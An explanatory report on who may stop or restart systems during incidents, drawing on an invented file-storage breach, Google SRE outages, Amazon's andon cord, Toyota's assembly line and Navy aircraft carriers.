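# Escalation levels and emergency shutdown authority in incident response at large online services

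## Who responds to an incident, and what they can stop

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, limiting and repairing damage when a computer system fails or comes under attack. An incident is an unplanned event that harms a service, its users or third parties, or threatens to, and needs an urgent response. Examples include a faulty software release that locks customers out of their accounts and an intruder copying their files. Large online services keep people on duty day and night for such events. At GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, the security response team is on call every hour of the year, according to the company's *Security Incident Response Guide*.

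Much of incident response consists of stopping things. A stop is any deliberate interruption of a system, from switching off one feature to shutting down everything. Because a stop usually deprives users of something, someone must have the authority to order it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025) is the current version of the standard US guidance, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3. Among the usual contents of a company's response policy, it lists a statement of which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, but it leaves each organisation to decide which roles have those powers.

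An invented case shows how companies commonly divide the authority to respond to an incident and shut down services. A file-storage company has several million customers, who can send one another links to their files. At 02:10 on a Sunday, its monitoring software raises an alert because downloads through shared links have tripled in fifteen minutes.

### The on-call responder

The alert goes to the phone of the on-call responder, the engineer on duty who acts first. She begins with triage, a quick judgement of whether the alert is false, indicates a fault she can easily correct, or signals the start of something serious. She has little information, but she knows that a new version of the sharing software went live at 01:40. Because a recent change is an obvious possible cause, she performs a rollback, which returns the software to its last working version.

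Rolling back to the previous version is the narrowest kind of stop. Customers lose only what the new version added, as long as the new version has not changed stored data in a way the old one cannot read. PagerDuty, which sells software for alerting on-call staff, gives rollback as the remedy for a bad release in *During an Incident*, part of its public response guide. The engineer rolls back without asking anyone's permission. On-call engineers at Google typically work the same way, fixing an outage first and writing up the cause afterwards.

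The downloads do not slow. At 02:25 she disables the downloading of whole folders by link, using a kill switch, a control that engineers built in advance to stop a component quickly without a new software release. This time customers notice, because anyone trying to fetch a shared folder gets an error message, though single files still open. The strange traffic drops for two minutes, then resumes one file at a time, heavily enough that one of the company's three data centres begins to fail and customers in that region cannot open anything.

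### Severity levels

The problem is now too large for one engineer, so she raises its severity level. Companies grade incidents by severity so that responders already know whom to call, how fast, and what those people may do. The sample below follows the five levels in PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, where a lower number means a more urgent problem. The examples are from the invented company.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
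|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-1 | Critical harm to a large number of customers, or a security flaw that exposes their data | An intruder is copying customers' files | Incident commander, notice to internal stakeholders, public notice |
| SEV-2 | Critical fault that keeps many customers from using the product | Files will not open across a whole region | Incident commander and full response |
| SEV-3 | Partial loss of function, or a fault likely to become SEV-2 | Folder downloads fail for some customers | Urgent call to the team that owns the service |
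| SEV-4 | Minor fault that customers can work around or do not see | One server out of many fails | Low-urgency call to the same team |
| SEV-5 | Cosmetic fault | A button is out of line | A ticket for later |

PagerDuty treats everything above SEV-3 as a "major incident". If staff are unsure of the level during an incident, they assume the higher one and review it afterwards instead of arguing about it at the time. The level also affects what responders can stop, because they may take riskier steps to resolve a more severe problem. An engineer who would hesitate to cut off a data centre over a SEV-3 has more freedom to do so at SEV-1.

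The scheme can underrate a serious danger that has done no visible damage, because most of its definitions describe harm that customers already feel, and a fault that is only likely to become a SEV-2 is graded one level lower. Nelson and colleagues suggest a wider set of factors, including how critical the affected system is, how far an attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and whether the organisation could recover. PagerDuty advises other companies to make their definitions specific and tie them to a measure such as the percentage of users affected. Such a measure makes grading faster, but it is a poor guide to the severity of a theft that no user has noticed.

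Raising the level is a form of escalation, a word with several meanings. According to O'Reilly's *Scaling the Incident Response*, a chapter from a book on incident management, people in IT use it for taking a decision to a higher manager and for calling the next person on the list when the first does not answer. Firefighters use it for requesting more or different resources. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" only for added resources or changed time frames, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. Companies ordinarily use "escalation" for all of these, which is unhelpful because a responder may need more engineers without needing a senior manager.

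### The incident commander

At SEV-2 the engineer's call brings in an incident commander, who directs the response to that incident whatever their ordinary rank. The role comes from firefighting. After fires devastated Southern California in 1970, the US Forest Service and its partner agencies found that they had planned separately, lacked a shared vocabulary and sent fire engines past one another to fires the other department could have reached sooner. They responded with the Incident Command System of 1974, a common structure for managing any large emergency. The full system has 36 named roles, according to Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* (2021), and software companies adopted only parts of it, mainly the commander role. Chapman (2018), in *Mastering Outages with Incident Command for DevOps*, named Google, PagerDuty and Atlassian among the companies that based their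 practice on the system.

In PagerDuty's version, the commander appoints a deputy, who watches the level of severity and can take over, and a scribe, who records what people find and do. Subject matter experts, usually the engineers who own the affected components, investigate and propose remedies but act only when the commander tells them to. The commander does not work on the systems directly. One liaison writes to customers, and another updates the executives roughly every half hour. According to O'Reilly's chapter, one person can manage five to seven people, so a commander with thirty engineers on the call splits them into groups and deals only with the group leaders.

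The incident command structure exists alongside the company's ordinary hierarchy of engineers, managers, directors and chief executive, which remains in place after the incident. Under the rules in PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, the commander outranks everyone on the call until the incident ends, and a trained intern may hold the post. If an executive interrupts with a contrary order, the commander asks whether the executive wants to take command. An executive who says yes takes on all the commander's duties, while one who says no must stop interrupting or leave the call.

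A senior person can still make the decision, but only by openly taking command and, with it, responsibility for the rest of the response. O'Reilly's chapter includes "business reasons" for putting a higher-ranking person in charge among the normal grounds for transferring command. The rule prevents the narrower and more common problem of two people giving orders at once.

The commander in the invented case joins at 02:40. He plans to have the network team send the failing region's traffic to the other two data centres. This takes a whole site out of use while customers keep their service, provided the other sites have room for them. Otherwise the overload spreads. He asks the group whether anyone has strong objections, the wording PagerDuty prefers because a general request for agreement sets everyone talking at once. Nobody objects, so the team diverts the traffic. PagerDuty also teaches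 its commanders that a wrong decision is better than none, which is better advice for outages than for some of the situations discussed below.

### The security analysts

A second team, the security operations centre, watches the same systems for signs of attack. Many of these centres sort their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts monitor incoming alerts, dismiss the false ones and pass on the rest. Tier 2 analysts investigate those, work out how far an intruder has got and often begin containment. Tier 3 specialists analyse difficult intrusions and search for attackers who haven't triggered an alert. The number of tiers and the duties of each vary between companies. An analyst's tier is unrelated to the severity of the incidents they may encounter, so the most junior person on shift may well be the first to see a SEV-1.

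These analysts find it particularly difficult to stop things because, according to SANS's *Strategy 2*, the centre is responsible for protecting systems that it does not own. The server that an analyst wants to disconnect belongs to another team, which has its own reasons for keeping it running. The second strategy in MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) is therefore to give the centre the authority to do its job. Without a charter agreed beforehand, an analyst has to negotiate with the owner while the attack continues.

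At 02:55 a Tier 2 analyst traces the downloads to a server inside the company that makes nightly backups. Someone has broken into it and is using its access key to collect customers' files. The release at 01:40 was a coincidence. The commander raises the incident to SEV-1, and the task is now containment, which Nelson and colleagues define as preventing the expansion of an incident. They advise organisations to set the criteria for containment in advance and to consider automating some of it, for example by having software move an infected computer to an isolated network. They also want the people handling the incident to be able to choose containment measures manually. Each measure should also have an expected lifetime, so that it is clear whether someone must remove a workaround within hours or can leave it in place for two weeks.

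The analyst isolates the machine by cutting its network connections, but leaves it switched on so that investigators can examine it. PagerDuty's *Life as a Security Incident Responder* also describes disconnecting office computers with malware before inspecting them. Isolation cuts off only one machine, but it also stops tonight's backups.

The intruder may have copied the key and could use it from elsewhere, so at 03:05 the commander orders the security team to revoke it. Revoking a credential (a password, key or other proof of identity) stops everything that depends on it, wherever it runs, which can be much more than people expect. The sharing service used the same key to check with another program whether a link was still valid, and those checks now get no response.

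Engineers decided long before the incident what the sharing service would do if a check stopped working. A system fails open if it lets requests through when this happens, and fails closed if it refuses them. If the sharing service failed open, every link would work, including those that customers had cancelled. It fails closed instead, so no shared link works. The better setting depends on the system. A broken spam filter should probably let mail through, because losing all mail is worse than receiving some spam, while a broken check on who may read a medical record should keep everyone out until it recovers. Failing closed amounts to an automatic stop, and in this case it has turned the loss of one key into an outage of the whole sharing service.

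### The executives

By 04:00 the analysts have found signs that the intruder read a file containing other keys, but they cannot tell which. The only step broader than those the team has tried is a full shutdown of the service, and the commander asks the executives whether to order it. Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may make the decisions on high-impact actions such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. Under Google's guidance for security incidents, executives typically make such decisions, with the commander advising them as the expert. The commander may act alone in extreme danger, such as when a power grid is close to catastrophe.

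Responders escalate because a shutdown has consequences that no engineer can weigh. Lawyers have to decide whether the company must notify regulators, customers may have contracts that promise continuous service, and somebody has to speak to the press. PagerDuty's *Security Incident* assigns contact with law enforcement to a vice-president or director of engineering and the public statement to the marketing team. PagerDuty first brings in the people who can act on the systems, then invites executives and lawyers as early as possible.

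Executives also settle conflicts between incidents. Great Circle's *Area Command*, by a consultant who formerly led incident management at Slack, describes nights when several teams each needed sole use of the system that releases new software. Slack then appointed a coordinator above the individual commanders. This happened roughly twice a year, usually for about an hour. The coordinator handled what the consultant calls "sacrifice decisions", which accept a worse result in one incident for a better one in another. When the choice was large enough, the coordinator framed it for executives to decide.

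At 04:20 the chief executive orders the file service offline. Several million customers lose access to their files.

### Stopping too late and stopping too much

Ordering the shutdown could be a mistake, and so could failing to order it. A stop is delayed if it comes after harm that an earlier stop would have prevented, and excessive if it is unnecessary, or broader or longer than the danger required. If the analysts had needed a vice-president's signature to revoke the backup server's key, the intruder might have kept copying files for another hour. If the logs later prove that he never used a second key, the shutdown will have protected nobody, although the responders could not have known that at 04:20.

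Professional advice differs on how quickly to shut systems down during an attack. PagerDuty tells its responders to stop an attack "via any means necessary", up to and including turning off a data centre. Google's guidance lists taking systems offline before understanding the full scope of an attack as a common mistake. The reasoning is that an attacker, unlike an outage, can react. An intruder who sees a machine go offline knows that he has been found, and may hide where investigators have not searched or destroy what he can before leaving. But Nelson and colleagues warn that an attacker left in place for observation can extend his access or break into other systems, and they say the response team should consult the legal department before trying this.

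Whether to act at once depends largely on whether the harm is still growing. Google's guidance itself allows extreme measures when the risk is imminent and clearly identifiable. In the invented case, customers' files were leaving every minute, so cutting off the backup server immediately is hard to fault. Waiting an hour is easier to justify when an intruder is sitting quietly on one unimportant machine, though the investigators are then betting that he stays quiet. The full shutdown is harder to judge because it rested on a suspicion about keys that nobody had yet seen the intruder use.

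### Three powers, and the restart

The question of who "can" stop a system covers three different powers. Technical ability means having a working control, the login for it and the knowledge to use it. Permission to stop is the company's consent, preferably given in writing and in advance. Authority to restart is the right to decide that the danger has passed. A company's decision rights are its written assignment of permission to stop and authority to restart.

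Permission to shut down a service and the technical ability to do it can easily belong to different people. The on-call engineer may well be able to take down all three data centres but not be allowed to do so over one slow server. The chief executive has permission but would not know which command to run. People can also lose the ability during an incident, for example if the kill switch requires the same login system that has just failed. Nelson and colleagues recommend that everyone with a duty in the response hold the authority needed to fulfil it, though authority to order a shutdown is of little use without a control that still works during the incident.

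Offshore oil drilling offers a precedent for separating the power to stop work from the power to restart it. US safety rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, require an operator's safety programme to include both "stop work authority" and "ultimate work authority" as separate items. Any worker who sees an imminent risk may stop the work, as Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* reported when regulators introduced the requirement. Work resumes only when the person on the facility with ultimate authority determines that the danger does not exist or has passed, and someone must record that decision in writing, according to FindLaw's *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*.

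The reason to let many people stop work but only a few restart it is that a mistaken restart brings the danger back, while a mistaken stop loses only some hours of work. This reasoning applies only partly to online services, where a mistaken shutdown immediately cuts off customers who had no say in it. Companies therefore have more reason to limit who may order the broadest stops. If approval to restart is slow or hard to get, a responder may also hesitate over even a small stop, knowing how long it could last.

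Nelson and colleagues want everyone involved in a restart to know in advance which authorisations each step requires. Responders check restored machines for traces of the intruder, fix the weakness that let the intruder in, and verify the work before putting anything back online. They then confirm with each system's owners that it is running normally, and keep monitoring it. At the file-storage company, the security team replaces every key in the file that the intruder read, and at 07:30 the commander recommends a restart, which the chief executive approves. Customers can open their own files again by 08:10, but shared links stay off until Tuesday, when the team that owns them has given the sharing service a separate key.

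## Google: on-call engineers act first

At Google, the engineer on duty usually takes the first steps to stop a failing service, and more senior people join if the problem grows. Many of these engineers belong to site reliability engineering (SRE), the department that keeps products such as Search and Gmail running. Google describes their work in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* and its companion, *The Site Reliability Workbook*. Both books include incidents that went badly, but Google chose which ones to publish, so the books are a poor guide to how often its engineers get these decisions wrong.

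### How Google assigns command

Incident Management at Google (IMAG) is the company's version of the Incident Command System. According to the *Incident Response* chapter of Google's workbook, whoever declares an incident typically becomes its commander. The commander can appoint an operations lead, who works on the repair, and a communications lead, who keeps colleagues and customers informed. The commander does each job until someone is appointed to it. In a very large incident, several teams may each have a commander, but Ward (2023), in *Large Scale Incident Management at Google*, stresses that one person still directs the whole response.

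Only the operations team should change the system during an incident. Google's *Managing Incidents* shows why with an invented outage, in which a sleepy developer phones a colleague, who thinks of a small performance improvement and installs it without telling anyone. The servers that were still running restart with his change and fail.

To hand over command, the outgoing commander briefs the successor, says "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stays on the call until the successor clearly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident then learns who is in charge.

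One Thursday at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time, an engineer in London received an alert that customers could not create new clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software across groups of machines. She declared an incident at 7:06 and so became its commander. By 9:10 a dozen people had joined the discussion and nobody knew the cause. Because a colleague in Seattle knew IMAG better, she passed command to him before the usual 10:00 shift change and stayed on as operations lead. This fits the rule in Crume, Cepoi and colleagues' *Incident Management Guide* that incident roles depend on knowledge and context instead of reporting chains.

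### What an engineer may do alone

Google expects an on-call engineer to be working on the system within minutes of an alert. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical limits of 5 minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These limits are based on how much downtime the company will accept. A service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If an engineer spent ten minutes trying to reach a vice-president before acting, most of that time would be gone.

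The engineer does not have to understand a fault before acting on it. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* lists emergency options that include sending traffic to a healthy site, refusing all traffic to keep an overload from spreading, and disabling parts of the system. Google calls such measures generic mitigations because they work against many different faults. It also calls them blunt instruments because they can disrupt things that were working.

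The London engineer's team had no such measure ready. By 9:56 it had traced the fault to a corrupt software image, a packaged copy of a program that each new cluster downloads. Google's reviewers concluded that returning all images to an earlier version then would have ended the trouble by about 10:00. Errors stopped at 12:11, after the team had spent an hour rebuilding software and then found a simpler repair. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* argues for preparing such tools because building a broadly useful remedy in advance is much easier than learning to diagnose faults faster.

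On-call engineers also have a duty to call for help. In Ward's words, the on-call engineer's job is "to make sure the problem is fixed, not to fix the problem". *Managing Incidents* recommends declaring an incident if the repair needs a second team, customers can see the fault, or an hour of concentrated work has not solved the problem.

### Google Home: a good stop and a bad restart

On Monday 22 May 2017, the developer on call for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, happened to notice on a traffic graph that the speakers were downloading the files they use to recognise their owners' voices every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He halted the release of a new software version, which had reached a quarter of users, and filed a bug report.

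Another developer connected the extra traffic to a bug that the team already planned to fix. The team obtained a temporary increase in the quota, the limit on how many requests the servers accept, and resumed the release. But the known bug explained only part of the traffic. On 31 May, with the new version on half of all devices, customers began reporting that their speakers answered every command with an error message. The team raised the quota again, the complaints stopped, and the release continued.

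The bug reached every device on Saturday 3 June, when few developers were at work. Half of users' requests failed that weekend. The support team gave the bug top priority only on Sunday, and the on-call developer then asked an SRE to move traffic away from one failing cluster. The errors moved to other clusters, which was further evidence that the quota was the problem. At 3:33 p.m. the developers' manager raised the quota once more, and the speakers recovered.

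Nobody declared an incident, though Google concluded that the team should have done so when problems first appeared. By the tests in *Managing Incidents*, the team clearly should have declared one on 31 May, because customers could see the fault. The case for declaring one on 22 May is weaker, because the team believed it had found the cause. Declaring an incident on either date would have put the developers of the speaker software and the server software in the same discussion. A misunderstanding between those two groups misdirected the investigation.

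The developer on call had enough authority to stop the release, and did so nine days before customers complained. The damage came from restarting it on the basis of a mistaken diagnosis. Google's reviewers said the team should have kept the release on hold until it fully understood the cause. The case supports making a restart harder to authorise than a stop, as the offshore drilling rules do.

### Testing the controls and building a "big red button"

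Engineers with every permission they need can still find that a control does not work. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an exercise in which SREs planned to block access to one test database out of a hundred, to find which services had hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, staff and outside users lost access to key systems.

The SREs abandoned the exercise at once and tried to reverse the permissions change. The reversal failed because nobody had tried the procedure in a test environment. They then used a method they had already tested to restore access through the database's replicas, while developers fixed the underlying software flaw. Restoring full service took up to an hour. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before exercises on this scale.

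*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends having a "big red button" for every other service that a given service depends on. The button is a simple, easily triggered action that reverses or shuts down whatever caused the trouble. The paper advises engineers to identify it before they make a risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a bad change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread.

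An untested emergency measure can also make an outage worse. When YouTube failed worldwide for fifteen minutes in 2016, engineers tried to reduce the load with a risky procedure and set off a chain of further failures. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the risk of a remedy should be proportionate to the severity of the outage. Cloudflare's engineers later discovered that even a tested control may depend on the system that has failed.

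### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google had prepared a red button, an emergency off switch, for the fault that took down much of its cloud business in June 2025. Google's report, which its customer Ventrata republished in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes in detail how long the button took to use.

The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks customers' requests against Google's policies, such as limits on how much each customer may use. On 29 May Google added a new kind of check. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but it ran only when a certain type of policy existed, and none did yet, so the gradual release did not test the new check. The code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on a feature for a few users first. It had a red button that could switch off the new check.

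At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. Google copies such data around the world within seconds, so Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields, and crashed again each time it restarted.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | SREs begin triage |
| Within 10 minutes | They identify the cause and start putting the red button in place |
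| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete and regions begin to recover, smaller ones first |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region recovers |

Most of the first 40 minutes passed after engineers had diagnosed the problem. They spent about 15 minutes preparing the button and up to 15 more distributing it, although Google had shipped it with the code two weeks earlier. Google did not explain the preparation time or say who approved the rollout, so part of the delay could have been a wait for permission. Based on the published timings, a button that worked immediately would have saved more time than a faster diagnosis.

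The stop took minutes to apply, but us-central1, one of the busiest regions, took longer to recover because restarting Service Control there overloaded a database. The program's many copies all queried the same database as they started. Programs normally avoid this with randomised exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after every failure. Service Control did not do this, so the engineers had to limit how quickly copies could start and send some of the traffic to other databases.

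Google could not warn its customers promptly because its status page was down too. Ventrata, whose web checkout and payments relied on Google, told its own customers of a problem about 42 minutes into the incident, before Google had posted anything. Some companies had lost the monitoring they ran on Google's cloud, so they had no independent way to see what was wrong.

After the recovery, Google froze all changes to Service Control and all manual policy updates. It also promised to make the program fail open, which is sensible for a usage limit because at worst some customers briefly exceed their allowance.

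### Why Google can delegate

Another Google outage illustrates the case for delegation. One Friday an engineer sent a configuration change to the infrastructure that protects Google's services from abuse. Nearly all of Google's externally facing systems began to crash, along with many of the tools staff would have used to investigate. The engineer saw colleagues complain that they could not reach internal systems, guessed that the change was responsible, and reversed it within five minutes of sending it. The on-call engineers declared an incident some minutes later.

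No senior manager could have acted as quickly, and few people knew exactly what had just changed. Google advises responders to find the person whose action triggered an emergency, because that person often knows the most about it. A wrong decision would also have done little harm, since the engineer could have sent the change out again that afternoon if it had proved harmless. Google admits that luck helped, because the engineer was following live discussions that the release process did not require anyone to watch.

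The case for letting on-call engineers act quickly is weaker when a wrong first guess could do damage. Google warns that stress pushes people towards habitual reactions. In its example, an alert has had the same outside cause three times in a week, and the engineer who sees it a fourth time will be tempted to assume that cause again. The Google Home team made a similar mistake when it blamed a bug it already knew about. Such mistakes are tolerable when on-call engineers act first only if the engineers can undo what they did.

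Acting first also depends on how engineers are treated afterwards. Google's engineers write a postmortem, a review of what happened and why, after every significant incident. These reviews are blameless, meaning that they look for faults in systems and procedures and do not punish individuals for honest mistakes. *Being On-Call* lists blameless postmortems, clear escalation paths and well-defined procedures among an on-call engineer's most important resources. Ward argues that a company gets complete information only if people can come forward without fear of the consequences.

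An engineer who expects punishment has reason to wait before stopping a service, because a needless stop is visible and easy to blame on one person, while the harm from ten minutes' hesitation is harder to trace. Fear of punishment would also discourage people from admitting that they caused a problem. In the Friday outage, the engineer who had sent the change told the on-call team that it was the likely cause, so they did not have to search for it.

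For blameless reviews, Crume and colleagues ask reviewers to remember that everyone involved had good intentions. That assumption is reasonable after a botched release, but not when an employee is stealing data. Even when no one is blamed, Google tells staff to hold one another accountable for completing the improvements that a postmortem recommends.

### Stops that are hard to undo

Most of the stops described so far were easy to reverse, so delegating them is easiest to justify. It is harder to justify letting one engineer take an irreversible step. But sometimes the system is already doing something irreversible, and stopping it is the safe option.

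On-call engineers acted first when Google's automation began wiping disks. Engineers had submitted two requests to decommission the same small group of servers. On the second request, the automation received an empty list of machines, treated it as meaning all machines, and queued every machine at such small sites worldwide for erasure. When alerts arrived from around the world, the on-call engineers disabled all of their team's automation. They had no reason to wait for approval, because pausing it could at worst have delayed some maintenance. Within an hour they had moved the traffic to larger sites, and users noticed at most some slowness. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days, and the last machines took a month or two.

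Sometimes the restart itself is the dangerous step. In 2015 lightning struck the power grid near a Google data centre in Belgium four times in two minutes, and many disks briefly lost power. The affected machines needed a restart, but some were still running customers' virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which a restart would have destroyed. The storage team's on-call engineer remained in command throughout because that team could best see the effect on customers. Staff immediately restarted the machines that held no customers' work. For the others, the commander brought in the team responsible for virtual machines and had engineers write new tools to move the virtual machines before the restart. Delegating command to the on-call engineer worked because the engineer separated the steps that staff could take at once from those that needed another team.

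Some emergencies leave engineers little time to act. On 15 July 2026 a fault on the electricity grid disabled the cooling in a data centre in the Netherlands. According to the incident report from Google Cloud (2026), the temperature in the hall reached 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines, at 18:29 Pacific time. Engineers began shutting down the servers and network equipment behind Google Cloud VMware Engine at 19:00 and finished at 19:55. Cooling returned at 21:05, but VMware Engine did not recover until 02:36 the next morning, and another service in the same hall took until 08:42.

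Google had to choose between risking customers' data by leaving the machines on and accepting a certain loss of hours of service by switching them off. It did not explain why the shutdown started 31 minutes after the temperature crossed the limit. The delay may have been due to hesitation, a search for the right people or the time needed to prepare. Google now plans to improve the automatic triggering of shutdowns when temperatures rise quickly. Setting the trigger in advance would let staff debate the right temperature under normal conditions, so nobody would have to weigh customers' data against their service during an emergency.

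Google has also begun to let AI agents carry out some mitigations on their own. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* warns that mistakes in production have serious consequences. One safeguard it describes is a system that labels each incident with categories of risk. An agent can check these labels before it acts.

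## Amazon: staff who can stop a sale, and engineers who switched off automation

Amazon's customer service agents can take a product off the company's website. This power is comparable to that of Google's on-call engineers, though those engineers usually know the software they are stopping. The idea came from Toyota's car factories, where workers use a device called the andon cord to signal a fault. In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, had to switch off automatic systems that normally keep its services running.

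### The cord in the car factory

A Toyota worker who notices something wrong on the assembly line pulls an overhead rope or presses a button. This lights a numbered lamp on a signboard called the andon, and a team leader hurries to the station with that number. The line keeps moving until it reaches the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, and stops there if the fault remains. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), by the manufacturing consultant Mark Graban, explains that Toyota delays the stop to give the leader time to solve the problem and to keep the workstations in step with one another if the line does halt.

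The interval is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to another post on Lean Blog (2026). If a leader clears the fault in that time, they pull the cord again and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way. People often mistake the cord for an instant off switch, and Toyota UK's *Andon* describes it as one. When a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant described it differently, the company replied that both versions were essentially correct, because the line eventually stops if nobody resolves the issue.

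A pull therefore starts a countdown, and production halts unless someone deals with the fault. Under Toyota's rule, the line stops if the leader does not come, whereas it would keep running if stopping required the leader's permission.

In *The triumph of lean production*, written for the BBC, Schifferes (2007) described how workers used the cord at the Kentucky plant. One worker pulled it because a seatbelt fitting would not go in properly, and five colleagues gathered round and soon fixed the problem. Workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week.

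Frequent small stops can prevent a much larger one. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) gives the example of Stellantis, which owns Chrysler. In 2024 its chief executive said that too many of its American vehicles needed repairs after assembly, citing the Michigan plant that builds the Ram 1500 truck. When the backlog of faulty vehicles grew large enough, he said, the company had to stop the main plant to clear it.

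### Customer service agents at Amazon

McKinsey Quarterly's *When Toyota met e-commerce* is a first-person account by an executive who joined Amazon in 2007 and soon proposed a cord for customer service. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, liked the idea, and the company introduced it in about six months.

The process starts when a customer contacts Amazon about a fault in a newly delivered product. The customer service agent offers a refund or a replacement. If the defect keeps recurring, the agent can also remove the product from the website until other staff have traced the problem and fixed it. Without this power, agents could only refund or replace each faulty item while other customers kept ordering the same product.

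Amazon's agents have less information than Toyota's workers, because they hear about the product but never see it. Their stop also takes effect without the short delay in which a leader at Toyota could prevent it. Toyota needs that delay because a stop idles everyone on the line, while Amazon can do without it because removing one product leaves the rest of the store open.

According to the executive, the cord eliminates tens of thousands of defects a year, and 98% of pulls are for a real defect. The 98% figure is encouraging, but it comes from the person who proposed the scheme, who did not explain how Amazon decided that a defect was real. It also covers only the occasions when agents pulled the cord, so it would not change if an agent heard five complaints about the kettle and did nothing. Such a high share could even mean that agents are too cautious, since acting on weaker evidence would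 catch more defects, though it would also lead to more mistakes.

Both front-line agents and software now pull products, according to Amazon's job advertisement *Sr. Manager, Program Management, WorldWide Andon Cord*. The software uses statistics and machine learning. The 98% figure refers to the judgement of front-line staff, so it does not measure how often the software is right.

Much of the advertised job concerns what happens after a pull. The manager would improve how quickly and how well staff resolve pulls, and would work with other teams on sellers' concerns. This suggests Amazon has found it harder to put products back on sale than to remove them.

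### What a mistaken removal costs the seller

Independent sellers own many of the products on Amazon, and they lose income when an agent makes a mistake. eComEngine (2016), which sells software to these sellers, explains that an andon cord notice means Amazon has suspended a listing until it has investigated complaints. Buyers may have complained that the product is broken or that it does not match its description. Stopping sales of a working product is still reasonable if its page misleads buyers.

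Sellers have a stronger grievance when nothing is wrong with the product or its description. According to *How to Handle Amazon Andon Cord Notifications?*, a guide from another company that serves sellers, some complaints come from customers who misused a product or ignored the instructions. The seller can send Amazon the instructions and quality-control records, and ask warehouse staff to do extra checks. Meanwhile, sales stop and the product may fall in Amazon's search results, so the loss can continue after the listing returns.

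Both companies profit from sellers who worry about such notices, and neither gives a rate of mistaken removals. Even at the executive's 2%, a thousand pulls would include twenty without a real defect. That may be acceptable to protect customers, but the mistakes hurt sellers, not Amazon's agents. When a Toyota worker pulls the cord needlessly, the people who lose time are nearby and can say so, whereas a seller has to appeal to Amazon. This makes a quick review of each removal more important.

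### Why the most junior person may need the power

The classic argument for giving such power to the lowest ranks comes from a study of aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines how the US Navy launched and landed aircraft so reliably with young crews that turned over almost completely about every forty months. The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* through training and across the Pacific.

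An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior, and was obliged to do so in the right circumstances. Officers might later review or criticise the decision, but they did not punish the sailor if it was wrong, and they often congratulated the sailor publicly if it was right.

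The main reason was that events on the deck could happen too quickly for an appeal up the chain of command. A captain also could not expect to spot every danger from the bridge because, as Rochlin and colleagues concluded, nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The obligation to stop a landing matters as much as the permission, because it makes keeping quiet a failure of duty. A sailor with only permission can keep quiet and hope that someone else has noticed the danger.

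Rank still mattered, and the researchers described it as the lubricant that made the informal arrangements work. The junior sailor's authority was also one safeguard among many, so an organisation that copies it without the others has copied only part of the system. When crews set the gear that catches landing aircraft, for example, as many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening for an error.

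The study also gives stronger evidence that the rule existed than that it prevented accidents. Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary, and they did not report how often sailors suspended operations or how often they were wrong to do so. They also found the Navy reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready. One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money and had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, which visibly increased the risks to people and equipment. Sailors' authority to halt a landing did not protect them from a decision to send the ship out undertrained.

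The need for speed is a weaker reason to let agents stop a sale at Amazon, because an agent who hears about a faulty kettle can usually wait a few minutes for a supervisor. Agents' knowledge is a better reason, because they hear the complaints first. The strongest reason is that Amazon can reverse their decision by putting the product back on sale.

### Whether staff use the power

Workers may have permission to stop and hardly ever use it. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007) points out that the BBC also reported that workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord twice a week, while Toyota's Kentucky workers pulled theirs 2,000 times. Ford's workers may have had fewer faults to report, or a different way of reporting them, but that can hardly account for a thousandfold gap.

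Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) reports that Ford worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. The BBC blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. According to Jeff Liker, a writer on Toyota's methods cited by Lean Blog, Ford later removed the team leader role after an unfavourable comparison with a sister plant that had no team leaders. Workers have little reason to keep pulling the cord if nobody responds.

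Fear may also keep workers from pulling the cord. Pulling it lights a lamp with the station's number and brings a supervisor over, while a worker who lets the fault pass goes home at the usual time and somebody else finds the defect later. Lean Blog argues that most workers elsewhere will therefore stay silent unless supervisors make pulling feel safe, and that the real test is how a supervisor treats someone who has been wrong twice in a row. Google's blameless reviews address the same fear among engineers.

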